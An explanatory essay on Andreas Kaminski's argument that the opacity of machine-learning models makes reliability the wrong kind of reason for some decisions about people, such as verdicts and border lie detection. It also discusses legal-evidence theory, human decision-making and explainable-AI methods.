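# Andreas Kaminski on machine learning, giving reasons and accountable decisions

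## What learning means in a machine, and why the result is opaque

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use machine learning to make or inform decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, which therapy to choose, or how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The software builds a statistical model from past cases and applies it to new ones. Such a model can be right very often even though nobody, including its developers, can follow how it arrives at a particular result. Philosophers call this opacity. The philosopher Andreas Kaminski argues that opacity is a moral problem for some decisions, even when the model is highly reliable. People can ask for the reasons behind a decision, and a method's reliability may be the wrong kind of reason to give them.

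Kaminski is professor of philosophy of science and technology at TU Darmstadt and, since 2014, has built up and led a department for the philosophy of computational science at HLRS, the federal high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart. According to Kaminski's own page, *Prof. Dr. Andreas Kaminski*, the research focuses on simulation and machine learning, and on trust and testimony. Kaminski's 2021 habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, was also on trust.

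The argument rests mainly on two texts. *Gründe geben* ("Giving Reasons"; Kaminski 2019), a German essay in a volume on the ethics of big data, sets out the case about decisions. Its account of opacity draws on *Mathematische Opazität* (Kaminski, Resch and Küster 2018), a more technical paper about computer simulation. Kaminski limits the 2019 essay's claim from the start. Some learning procedures produce far more opaque models than others, and he concedes that nobody has ruled out future mathematics that would make a network readable in much greater detail. Researchers have since begun to attempt this, with partial success.

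### A machine whose rule changes

Most machines are useful because they do the same thing every time. Someone presses a switch and the light comes on; if it stays dark, they conclude that something is broken. Kaminski describes such classical technology as a rule that turns an input *m* into an output *p* and is supposed to stay constant. Engineers work to keep it constant, and users rely on that.

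A learning algorithm changes the rule itself. The same input *m* can lead to *p* on one occasion and *q* or *r* on another, because the algorithm has meanwhile revised the model that connects input and output. Kaminski calls this transclassical technology. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, traces the term through the sociologist Niklas Luhmann back to Gotthard Günther's "trans-classical machine", and finds it apt for computers if one means adaptive systems based on machine learning. Kaminski had already worked on the distinction in a 2014 essay, "Lernende Maschinen" ("Learning Machines"), which revised the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's contrast between trivial and non-trivial machines so that it could apply to learning algorithms. The boundary between classical and transclassical machines is not sharp, since a classical machine can also respond to very fine differences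 in its input.

Machine learning is narrower than the word "learning" suggests. Developers start by supposing that the data have some structure worth finding. Millions of supermarket purchases look chaotic, but people planning a party buy different things from people with a baby at home. The algorithm builds a model of such structure and then alters the model so that it serves a given purpose better. One can order the same data in countless ways, and only a purpose makes some of them better than others. If the task is to recognise handwritten digits or sort people into risk classes, developers can count errors, and learning means that the number of errors falls. Kaminski warns that words like "autonomy" and "smartness" make this sound like something a person does. The improvement comes from great computing power and refined mathematics, and the machine can match certain human performances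 without imitating how people learn.

Developers often train a model once and then freeze it. A frozen digit reader behaves much like the light switch, because the same image gives the same answer every time. The rule then changes during training, and users notice the change, if at all, when an update arrives. Kaminski makes a related point about translation software, where a click still produces a translation, although the same sentence may be translated differently after further training. Repeatability can therefore survive machine learning quite well, so the argument about reasons must depend on something else being missing.

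Kaminski distinguishes two ways of understanding a machine. Practical understanding means knowing what follows from a given action. Epistemic understanding means being able to say why it follows and how input and output are connected. In daily life people need only practical understanding, and one benefit of technology is that it spares them the rest. They need epistemic understanding to judge how well a machine works or what its use will lead to. With classical technology, they can then turn to an expert who understands how the machine works inside. Whether such an expert exists for a learned model depends on how the model is built.

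### A credit tree and a digit network

A bank wants to predict whether a new customer is a high or low credit risk. It has records of past borrowers: age, sex, marital status, type of employment, savings, the report from the German credit bureau Schufa, and whether each person repaid on time. The developers set some of the records aside for testing. The algorithm builds a decision tree from the rest. It picks an attribute, splits the borrowers by it, then picks another attribute within each branch, and continues until the branches separate good risks from bad ones as well as possible.

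The order of the attributes matters because some carry more information than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 past borrowers defaulted. A split by sex might give two groups of 50 with ten defaulters in each, which does not help predict who will default. A split by credit report might give one group of 25 with 18 defaulters and another of 75 with two. Starting from a different attribute produces a different tree, and it is hard to show that any one tree is the best. The records set aside for testing then show how well the tree does on cases not used to build it.

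Decision trees can become very complex, but a loan officer with the tree on paper can usually trace a customer's path and find the fork where the application failed. The tree is a learned rule that experts can often follow in detail, so machine learning as such does not make a model opaque.

For contrast, Kaminski takes a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, an example from a video tutorial. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels lies over the digit, which gives 784 input units ("neurons"), each with a value from 0 for white to 1 for black. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and their values express how probable each digit is. In between lie two hidden layers of 16 units each. Every unit passes its value to all the units in the next layer. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further number called a bias, and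 puts the sum through a non-linear function:

*a* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaminski puts their total at 13,002. This follows from the sizes of the layers, because each connection has one weight and each unit after the input layer has one bias.

| Connection between layers | Weights | Biases |
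|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs to 16 units | 12,544 | 16 |
| 16 units to 16 units | 256 | 16 |
| 16 units to 10 outputs | 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

The network trains on images that people have already labelled with the right digit. A cost function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. Boge and Grünke give the standard rule in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. Each step replaces θ, the full set of parameters, with θ − ε*g*, where *g* is the direction in which the error rises most steeply and ε is a small step size. Training can repeat this over tens of thousands of passes through the data, and the final parameters contain no record of the steps that led to them.

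Kaminski calls the result opaque for three reasons. First, a weight in the network means little beyond being a weight, whereas a fork in the credit tree stands for something, such as savings. Second, the network has 13,002 parameters, too many for anyone to track what each contributes. Third, the parameters depend on one another non-linearly, so the influence of any single one is hard to isolate.

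The number of weights is probably the least important reason the network is opaque. If the ten outputs were weighted sums of the pixels, the network would still need 7,840 weights, but each would have a clear meaning, such as how much a darker pixel at one spot counts for or against a seven. Hidden layers remove that meaning because the effect of one weight on the answer then depends on the values of many others and on the image.

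The physicist Richard Feynman offered a test that helps here. On Feynman's view, people understand an equation if they can tell what should happen in given circumstances without actually solving it. Kaminski, Resch and Küster illustrate the difference with two cases. One is the parabola *f*(*x*) = *ax*². Anyone who grasps its structure can see that doubling *x* quadruples the result, whatever the numbers are. The other is a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from the study of air currents:

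*x*′ = −σ*x* + σ*y*
*y*′ = ρ*x* − *y* − *xz*
*z*′ = −β*z* + *xy*

Here *x* describes the movement of the air, *y* and *z* describe differences in temperature, and σ, ρ and β are constants. Each equation contains variables that the others govern. For some values of the constants, a tiny difference at the start leads to completely different behaviour later. Mathematicians can prove this, but they still cannot tell what the system will do by looking at the equations. They have to compute it step by step. Even three short equations can fail Feynman's test, which is further evidence that size is not the main reason for opacity.

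The digit network also fails the test, though less dramatically. A computer works out the network's answer in an instant, but nobody can predict how it will classify a given piece of handwriting by looking at its 13,002 numbers.

### Which kind of opacity this is

The general concept of "epistemic opacity" comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who coined the term in 2004, according to HLRS's *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*. He defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys was concerned with scientific method. People have long known that nature is hard to understand, and science exists to address that difficulty. The new worry was that scientists could no longer follow their own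 procedures.

Kaminski, Resch and Küster describe a case from climate research in which scientists ran the same program four times on the same machine with the same starting conditions, and got four visibly different distributions of water vapour near the equator. The scientists could not say for certain why. The computer may have rounded numbers in a different order, or the program, which many people had written, may have contained a bug. Checking the calculation by hand was impossible, because a typical simulation at the Stuttgart centre takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

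The three authors distinguish social, technical and mathematical opacity, which are mixed together in cases like this. Opacity is social when it comes from the division of labour, as when a researcher relies on colleagues' work that the researcher could not check. It is technical when people use a finished tool without knowing why it works, as pupils use Pythagoras's theorem without the proof. Both are everywhere in science, and in both cases somebody can in principle supply the missing insight. Mathematical opacity comes from the equations or the model, and there may be no expert who can supply that insight. The three are aspects of a situation that can occur together, so a single climate program can be opaque in all three ways.

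The 2018 paper distinguishes four cases of mathematical opacity: mathematicians have proved that it cannot be removed, the question is open, removal is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious, or better analysis would remove it. The paper gives the Lorenz system as an example of proven opacity but has no such proof for neural networks. It deals with simulations based on equations, and expresses confidence only that its results carry over to various learning systems, though not to all. Kaminski's own concession about future mathematics fits this. Classing the digit network as mathematically opaque is therefore a claim about the present state of knowledge, and an argument built on it has to be open to revision as that state changes.

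The philosopher of science Florian Boge raises a different objection, that none of this is new. In a related 2018 paper, Kaminski had argued that a technical device can in principle be fully inspected, and that real opacity arises only when technology and mathematics become entangled. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge calls this half right. Makers of measuring instruments also only partly know how their products behave in detail. Much of their knowledge comes from rules of thumb or practical experience, and the uncertainties grow when instruments from several makers work together. Even a device with few parts can have such uncertainties. On Boge's account, machine learning is no more deeply opaque than the instruments laboratories have long used.

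Boge developed the argument more fully with Paul Grünke. Every step of a learning algorithm follows from its code, so a being with vastly greater powers of calculation could go through all of them. Boge and Grünke therefore regard the opacity as contingent on human limits, even if no human will ever overcome them. They add that people can reduce the opacity by working together. At ATLAS, a large particle physics experiment at CERN, about 250,000 lines of simulation code come with some 70,000 lines of commentary, and the physicists continually test the components both individually and in combination.

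However, that example also supports the opposing view. The ATLAS code is fairly transparent to its users because physicists wrote each part for a purpose and can explain it, whereas nobody wrote the 13,002 parameters of the digit network. Boge and Grünke themselves say this produces a distinct kind of opacity, because the algorithm adjusts the parameters without anyone's guidance and the scientist who built it cannot read off afterwards how it came to succeed. They also grant, with Feynman, that someone can go through a calculation without having insight into it. Boge accepts that learning systems add a dimension to opacity, even if they add no depth, because it often remains unclear what a system has learned. In one study, physicists discovered that a network had been relying on particle masses only by removing information about those masses from the data and watching the network fail.

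Boge's comparison seriously weakens the claim that mathematical opacity is found only in computer simulation and some kinds of machine learning. The argument about decisions does not need that claim. It requires that no one can supply the insight when asked, and this may be true of a credit model whether or not it was already true of a particle detector.

### Two ways to justify a result

People may be entitled to rely on a result even if nobody can follow it. Humphreys tended to equate justification with insight, but Kaminski, Resch and Küster object that there are other ways to justify a result. They borrow two terms from the theory of knowledge, where the literature on them is large and intricate, and define them simply for their own purposes.

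Internalist justification rests on insight into how the parts of a case are connected. The model example is a mathematical proof. Someone who has worked through the proof of Pythagoras's theorem knows that the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle equals the other two squares combined, and also sees why this must be so. Externalist justification rests on the reliability of the method that produced the result. Someone who has never seen the proof may type the lengths of two sides into a calculator and trust the third length it gives, because the calculator has been right whenever anyone checked. Both people have good grounds for believing the result, but only the person who knows the proof can explain why it is true.

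Researchers who run simulations mostly trust them for the same kind of reasons people trust a calculator. They compare the output with measurements and other models, vary the settings to see how much the result changes, and test the program on simplified problems whose solutions they already know. Much of this depends on practical experience. The corresponding test for the digit network is to count how many images it classifies correctly among those it hasn't seen before.

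A single result can rest on both kinds of justification. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any flat map, combines an argument that mathematicians can follow with a computation too long to check by hand. Similarly, the developers of a neural network know its learning principle and data even when they cannot follow an individual answer. The less insight people have into a result, the more they must rely on externalist justification, and Kaminski accordingly writes that this is "often", not always, the only kind available for advanced learning systems.

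In the credit example, a customer who cannot follow the decision tree can ask the loan officer, and an officer who cannot follow it can ask whoever built it, until someone explains at which fork the application failed and why the fork is there. If the bank replaces the tree with a neural network that no expert can read in detail, no one can give that explanation. The bank can still answer the customer, but only by citing the network's record on other people's loans.

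## Why a reliable system may still give the wrong kind of reason

A bank that cites its model's record has given the customer a reason, and perhaps a good one. Kaminski's 2019 essay asks whether it is the right kind of reason. One can set out the argument in seven steps:

1. To treat something as a decision is to allow people to ask for the reasons behind it.
2. Reasons can be good or bad, so people can examine and criticise them. Causes cannot be good or bad in this way. A cause can only be necessary or sufficient for its effect.
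3. Learning algorithms build models that make or inform decisions, and many of these models are opaque even to experts.
4. Nobody can then give internalist reasons for the decision.
5. People can still give an externalist reason, namely that the method is reliable.
6. In some contexts, reliability is the wrong kind of reason.
7. In those contexts, a decision can rest on a highly reliable system and still lack the kind of reason it needs.

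Step 1 is about the concept of a decision. It makes sense to ask people for the reasons for their decisions, whereas nobody asks a flood for its reasons. Kaminski does not claim that people always justify their decisions, that doing so is easy, or that every attempt succeeds. An employer may hire someone on a hunch and explain it badly, but it still makes sense to ask the employer why. Kaminski calls a decision's openness to moral questioning and criticism through its reasons *Moralfähigkeit*, or moral assessability.

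Kaminski adds that if people must be able to ask for reasons, an answer must be possible in principle. A critic can agree but reply that the system's reliability is such an answer. Steps 1 to 5 alone are therefore not an objection to using any machine, and the argument depends on step 6.

### Quality and appropriateness

Kaminski asks whether a method is reliable enough to support a decision, which is a question about the quality (*Güte*) of the reason. He also asks whether reliability is the right kind of reason for that decision at all, which is a question about its appropriateness (*Angemessenheit*). A system with an excellent record can be reliable enough and still give the wrong kind of reason.

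Kaminski thinks critics of algorithms usually address quality, and he includes the studies of "machine bias", which he considers valuable. If researchers find that a credit model wrongly rejects good borrowers from one district twice as often as those from elsewhere, they have shown that the model is less reliable for those people, and the developers can respond with better data or a different model. If the repair works, the criticism no longer applies, but the only reason a rejected customer gets is still the model's track record.

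Research on bias can also raise questions about appropriateness. Someone might object to a bank using sex to predict defaults even if this made its predictions more accurate. That objection is about which facts may count as reasons, and it applies just as much to a decision tree that everyone can read. Kaminski, by contrast, is concerned with decisions for which people can give no reason except that the method is reliable.

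Reliability is often enough. People can use a thermometer without understanding how it works, and a doctor can act on a laboratory test without following the method in detail. Kaminski is less sure that reliability is enough for a learned diagnostic system whose decisions also take economic and legal considerations into account. He regards the question of where reliability suffices as a fairly new field of research.

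### The lie detector at the border

Kaminski's main example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and aimed to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before the journey, a traveller logs on to a website, uploads a passport image and answers questions from an animated border guard while being filmed by a webcam. At the border, a real guard scans the traveller's code and sees a score.

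The score comes from a component called the Automatic Deception Detection System. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, explain that its neural networks classify combinations of microexpressions, facial movements normally too slight to see. The developers assume that lying produces stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control or pleasure in deceiving, and that these affect a person's behaviour. The system calculates a probability of deception, and the guard makes the final decision. Patrick Breyer, a politician who sued for access to the project's documents, writes on his web page *iBorderCtrl* that the developers say they do not know what the system treats as signs of deception.

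The detector has serious quality problems. Minkin and Brandner report accuracy rates of 63 to 70% from a 2006 study and 74.6% from a 2018 study. Untrained people manage about 54%, while trained parole officers reached 76.7% in one study. The two tests of the detector involved only 39 and 30 people, most of them European men. Kaminski adds that someone told to lie in an experiment may behave differently from someone to whom entering the EU matters enormously. The Intercept's reporter answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four answers false. She saw the result only after filing a data access request. *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (The Skeptic, 2026) concluded that AI is no better than people at spotting liars.

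The project ended in August 2019 after pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Its closing report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, states that it validated the basic concept but contains no accuracy figures. Breyer won partial access to the documents in 2021, although Biometric Update's *Partial success in transparency lawsuit into EU's AI lie detector research* reported that the project's results could stay secret to protect commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023, according to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*. The Commission had given assurances that it did not plan to introduce deception detection at the border, but *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that the company leading the project had presented the results to Frontex, the EU's border agency. In 2024 Minkin and Brandner wrote that it was unknown whether the system would be deployed.

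Kaminski's argument about appropriateness does not rely on these failings. He supposes that the detector has a detection rate of 95%, which he calls unrealistically high, and that people would do worse. He then compares the detector with three imaginary ways of finding someone guilty.

### A judge who convicts on a statistic

In the first thought experiment, a court has no compelling evidence against an accused person, but the judge has a correct statistic that 95% of the people accused are guilty. The judge does not know how anyone arrived at this figure, which corresponds to the opacity of a learned model. The judge convicts, and Kaminski thinks the verdict is unjustified. A figure of 98% would not make it any more appropriate. He argues that a statistic supports predictions about a group, whereas the court has to establish the guilt of this individual.

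Kaminski's claim that the judge acts wrongly is more convincing than his explanation of why. A patient who hears that 95% of people with the same illness recover has learned something about their own prospects. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, warn that calling some evidence "about the individual" may only rename the problem. Courts rely on eyewitnesses even though they, too, are right only in a certain share of cases.

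The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, offers a more precise explanation, using a case with the same figure. Tice and Simonson each want Summers dead. They independently fire at him at the same moment, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell who fired it. The probability that Tice did is 95%, yet convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong.

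Thomson suggests that the evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness saw a red cab cause an accident, the cab looked red to the witness partly because it was red. The number of pellets in Tice's gun has no such connection with whose pellet hit Summers, so a jury that convicted him and was right would be right only by luck. Statistics can have the right connection, however. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

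This points to a weakness in Kaminski's analogy. The judge uses only the fact that the accused belongs to a group, while the detector measures the traveller's own face during the interview. If lying causes the movements the detector measures, its result has the kind of causal connection Thomson asks for.

It is uncertain whether lying causes microexpressions. Minkin and Brandner report that psychologists disagree about whether microexpressions reveal deceit, and that they may instead be signs of suppressed emotions. They also warn that the system might learn to disproportionately classify the expressions of people of non-European descent as deceptive. The system would then be much closer to the judge, because a traveller's origin would count as evidence of lying. Opacity matters here because nobody can tell just by inspecting the network what its result depends on.

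Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They imagine a stadium event with 1,000 people, of whom only ten bought tickets. If a court convicts John of gatecrashing simply because he was there, its finding is not sensitive, because the figures would have been almost the same if he had bought a ticket and the court would still have convicted him. A finding based on a video of John climbing the fence would be sensitive, because the video would probably not exist if he had paid.

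Kaminski's judge fails this test, since the statistic would be the same if the accused were innocent. The detector may pass if, for example, it wrongly flags only 5% of truthful travellers. When such a detector flags someone who lied, it most probably would not have flagged them if they had told the truth.

The analogy also has a numerical problem. A 95% detection rate means that the system catches 95 of every 100 liars, not that a flagged traveller has a 95% chance of being a liar. The following illustrative calculation, which is not Kaminski's, assumes that 1% of a million travellers lie and that the system wrongly flags 5% of those who tell the truth.

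| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Truthful | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged travellers (about 16%) are liars. With the same error rates, the share would reach 95% only if half of all travellers lied. The judge's statistic is therefore much better evidence of guilt than the detector's flag, even with the generous accuracy that Kaminski assumes. Supposing that 95% of flagged travellers are liars would remove this difference in quality, but not the difference between group membership and a measurement of the person.

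Enoch and colleagues also raise a challenge to Kaminski's whole approach. They imagine choosing which of two criminal justice systems their children will live under. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge of guilt. The other does less well by that standard but is less likely to convict the innocent. They would choose the second, more accurate system, and regard the opposite choice as a fetish about knowledge. If an opaque method did make fewer mistakes, refusing to use it would mean accepting more wrongful convictions for the sake of better reasons.

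They do defend the law's suspicion of statistics, but on practical grounds. If courts convicted everyone at the stadium, John would gain nothing by buying a ticket. This objection doesn't apply to the imagined detector, because telling the truth cuts a traveller's chance of being flagged from 95% to 5%.

Michael Pardo disputes part of this account, arguing that a related property called safety matters in law, rather than sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre reply to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) and remain generally sceptical about letting the theory of knowledge decide legal policy. However, the 2012 paper leaves open the possibility that blame requires knowledge and that some legal findings depend on blame being appropriate. This possibility is the most useful one for Kaminski because his examples concern guilt.

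### Police whose mistakes are absurd

In Kaminski's second thought experiment, police identify the right person in 99.5% of cases, but nobody can follow how they do it. In the other 0.5%, their conclusion is so far off that anyone able to follow the case would see the mistake at once. Nobody knows which cases these are or can clear them up afterwards. It is like a lottery in which some innocent person draws the losing ticket. Kaminski doubts that this is an appropriate way to determine guilt.

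He bases the comparison on two studies of image recognition. In 2017 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio altered images with fine patterns that people could hardly see. The model had correctly classified one object as a washing machine, but now classified it as a safe or a loudspeaker. In 2018 Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a picture of a room containing a person, a laptop, a cup, books and a chair. The model then missed or misidentified some of these objects, although the elephant was not near them. Whether this happened depended on small changes in the elephant's position.

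Such pictures are called adversarial images because researchers alter them to test whether a model can be fooled. The studies show that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. They do not show how often this happens when nobody tampers with the input. They are also eight or nine years old, so they cannot establish how often image models from 2025 or 2026 fail this way. A newer model may have better average accuracy, but that does not show that it never makes such mistakes. Anyone who uses this objection against a current system needs evidence about that system.

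When a model is wrong about a picture, people can see the mistake. Kaminski worries about uses where they have no quick and independent check, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime or judging whether a traveller is trustworthy. In these cases, a strange mistake may look exactly like a correct result.

It is not clear that the strangeness matters much in itself. An innocent person is no better off if the police convict them through an understandable mistake. The greater problem is that nobody can find or correct the error, and this does not follow from opacity alone. An accused person with a solid alibi can show that the police are wrong without knowing anything about their method. Kaminski's case works because he assumes that no such correction is possible. That assumption fits a lie detector better than many other systems, since travellers can't easily prove that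 they meant to tell the truth.

The objection also depends on the police making mistakes, and would disappear if they stopped. It does show that an accuracy rate leaves out an important matter, whether people can find and correct the remaining errors. But one could treat this as a demanding standard of quality, so the objection does not yet show that reliability is the wrong kind of reason.

### Police who are never wrong

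In the third thought experiment, the police identify the culprit correctly every time, and nobody has grounds to suspect a mistake. But the police cannot show how the person is connected to the deed. Kaminski thinks people would be convinced that the accused is guilty, yet the guilt would remain external to the accused and in a sense empty, because people could not see the accused as the author of what happened.

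Kaminski contrasts the infallible police, who supply only a name, with fingerprint and DNA evidence. The people in a courtroom may not understand in detail how experts match a print, but they have an idea of what a match means. It means that the accused touched the object, which can link them to the scene and the crime, depending on the circumstances.

Only the third case, at 100%, separates the appropriateness of a reason from the risk of error. The judge in the first case convicts one innocent person in 20, and the police in the second accuse one in 200, so a reader's unease may simply be about those people. Kaminski's remark that 98% would be no better than 95% suggests that the unease has another source, but it doesn't rule out error. The third case also needs a new explanation, because if every member of a group is guilty, there is no longer a gap between group and individual. Kaminski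 therefore relies on the missing connection between person and deed.

The accounts of statistical evidence give Kaminski little support here. Thomson wants the jury to be sufficiently sure that the facts before it guarantee the defendant's guilt. A method that never fails comes close to meeting this requirement, if its success is more than luck. Its findings also seem to be sensitive, since the police would not have named the accused if the accused had been innocent. Enoch and colleagues also use sensitivity to explain why DNA evidence is accepted, since investigators would probably not have found matching DNA at the scene if the accused had not committed the crime. On that view, the infallible police and the DNA laboratory are alike. Kaminski treats them differently because he wants an intelligible account of what the person did as well as assurance that the verdict is true.

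The example calls for caution because it is hard to imagine knowing that the police are never wrong. Someone would have to check their results against cases where ordinary evidence had shown who committed the crime. Readers may still doubt the police in the new case, despite Kaminski's stipulation, and mistake that doubt for an objection of principle.

A better reason to think that a name is not enough for a criminal verdict is that a court often has to decide whether a killing was murder, an accident or self-defence. To do so, it needs to know what the person did and why, which even a perfect identification doesn't establish. This supports Kaminski's conclusion about guilt without relying on the feeling that something is missing.

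The case fits the border less well, because there the alleged deed is a false answer and nobody doubts who gave it. A traveller flagged by a perfect detector lacks an explanation of why the answer counts as a lie. This may matter little if the guard responds by checking documents and asking further questions, because the check can turn up reasons the traveller can dispute. But if the guard refuses entry on the score alone, the traveller can dispute only the detector's record.

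## Whether explanations, human comparison or generated reasons answer the argument

Critics can answer Kaminski's argument in at least four ways: reliability is enough, people are no more transparent than machines, software can now supply explanations, or language models give reasons when asked. The 2019 essay discusses only the comparison with people at length. Readers mostly have to reconstruct how Kaminski could respond to the others.

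### A reliable method and a good policy

Philosophers of computer simulation have worked out in some detail why people may rely on results they cannot follow. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek present computational reliabilism, a form of externalist justification with four sources of evidence that a method is reliable. Simulation researchers already carry out two of these as checks, testing the program and varying its assumptions. The other two are a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. The account is about simulations, but they think much of it extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods for establishing reliability exist.

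Kaminski can accept all of this. In his essay, he calls reliability indispensable in practice, and computational reliabilism is about when people may believe a result, not what they owe someone affected by a decision. Durán himself makes a similar distinction. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), he and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors are entitled to believe a reliable medical system's results but need more than reliability to justify acting on them.

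In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) offer a defence that does deal with decisions. They distinguish the motivating reason that moves someone to act from the normative reason that shows the act to be right. In their example, John gives blood because he fears he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the act but does not justify it, since his own doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think that people affected by algorithms are owed normative reasons, which can be given without knowing how a model works. Similarly, an appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated grounds are sound, not what really moved the trial judge.

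Suppose a model places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital could defend his place by citing medical need, the chance of a successful transplant, expected years of life and the fairness of the distribution. Babic and colleagues hold that if the hospital can do this and the model is reliable, people can trust the model even if nobody can explain it. They add that transparency alone would not help, because a readable procedure that lowered the chances of anyone with a red sports car would still be bad.

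This gives Tom more than a track record. In the nearest passage of his essay, Kaminski asks whether people can justify handing decisions over to such a system in the first place. The rest of his answer is a reconstruction. It could start from the appeal judge, who can read the trial judge's written opinion and find fault with the grounds given for this particular verdict. The hospital's reasons are about the queue, and someone still has to show that they put Tom where he is. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 older, sicker white patients all stand ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients. Anyone can see that this order needs explaining, but a single misplaced patient would be much harder to notice.

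How much this matters depends on the decision. When organs are scarce, Tom is owed mainly a fair rule, properly applied, and statistics about likely benefit belong in such a rule. A court with an excellent general policy for convicting people would still owe the accused a reason that concerns what they did. The defence is therefore strong for allocation but weak for verdicts. Credit is somewhere in between, because a bank can defend lending according to risk, but a customer whose file contains a mistake needs to know which entry counted against her.

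### People who lie or do not know their reasons

Kaminski raises the second objection himself. If machines do not make these decisions, people will, and people can lie about their reasons, whereas the developers of a learning algorithm at least know the principle by which it learns. He replies that when people lie, are unsure of their reasons or struggle to express them, others can still morally question and criticise what they say, even if it is vague, and what they seem to leave out.

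Zerilli, Knott and colleagues press the objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suggesting that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the complaint that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, at least in two kinds of situations.

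Psychology gives the objection some support. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts the finding but adds that when participants later saw the same pair of faces, they kept choosing the one they had defended. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many then defended the opposite view, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters concludes that giving a reason also commits a person to acting on it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if her next decision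 ignores experience.

The explanation software that Peters discusses has no such effect. Suppose it reports that a model predicted reoffending from a person's age, when the model actually used ethnicity. The report stays false unless a programmer notices and corrects it. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

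These experiments both support and weaken Kaminski's position. Someone who sticks to an invented reason becomes more predictable, but the original explanation was still false, and an applicant rejected on the first day gains nothing from the recruiter's later consistency. Choosing between faces is also very different from sentencing someone.

Kaminski's reply does not have to rely on the psychology. A loan officer who invents a reason still gives the customer something to dispute. If the officer says the customer's savings are too low, the customer can produce a bank statement, and the officer must then change the decision or find another reason. An officer whose reasons keep changing soon looks suspicious. This argument is again a reconstruction, since the essay does not spell it out, and it is limited because a prejudiced officer may have many respectable reasons to give. To expose the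 prejudice, someone would probably have to compare many of the officer's decisions, which is also how researchers look for bias in an algorithm.

The reply also changes what the argument seems to require. Opacity had been a problem because nobody had insight into how the decision came about. But people also lack this insight into a liar's decision, and a confused person may lack it even into their own. If liars and confused people can still meet Kaminski's standard, it must require that somebody offers reasons and has to answer for them. Insight then matters mostly because it helps people do this well.

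### What explainable AI can supply

Explainable AI tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. One widely used method, LIME, starts from a single case, such as a rejected loan application. It varies the details slightly, records how the model responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to those responses:

*g*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x*s are facts about the applicant, and the weights show how much each fact mattered for applicants close to this one. The sum approximates the model only for those applicants. As Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so another applicant would get different weights.

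Another method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing out credit. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a taxi ride that costs $20. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the passengers and divides the model's prediction among them.

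Both methods produce claims about what influenced an output, but even a correct claim of this kind does not by itself justify the output. A bank might truthfully tell a customer that her postcode lowered her score. This explanation is useful because it lets her object that her postcode should not have counted. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that people can often judge a decision without a complete or realistic account of the mechanism. It may be enough to describe the system as if it had beliefs and goals, provided the description matches its behaviour. For example, people can assess a chess computer's move if they know the position, the rules and that the program is set up to win.

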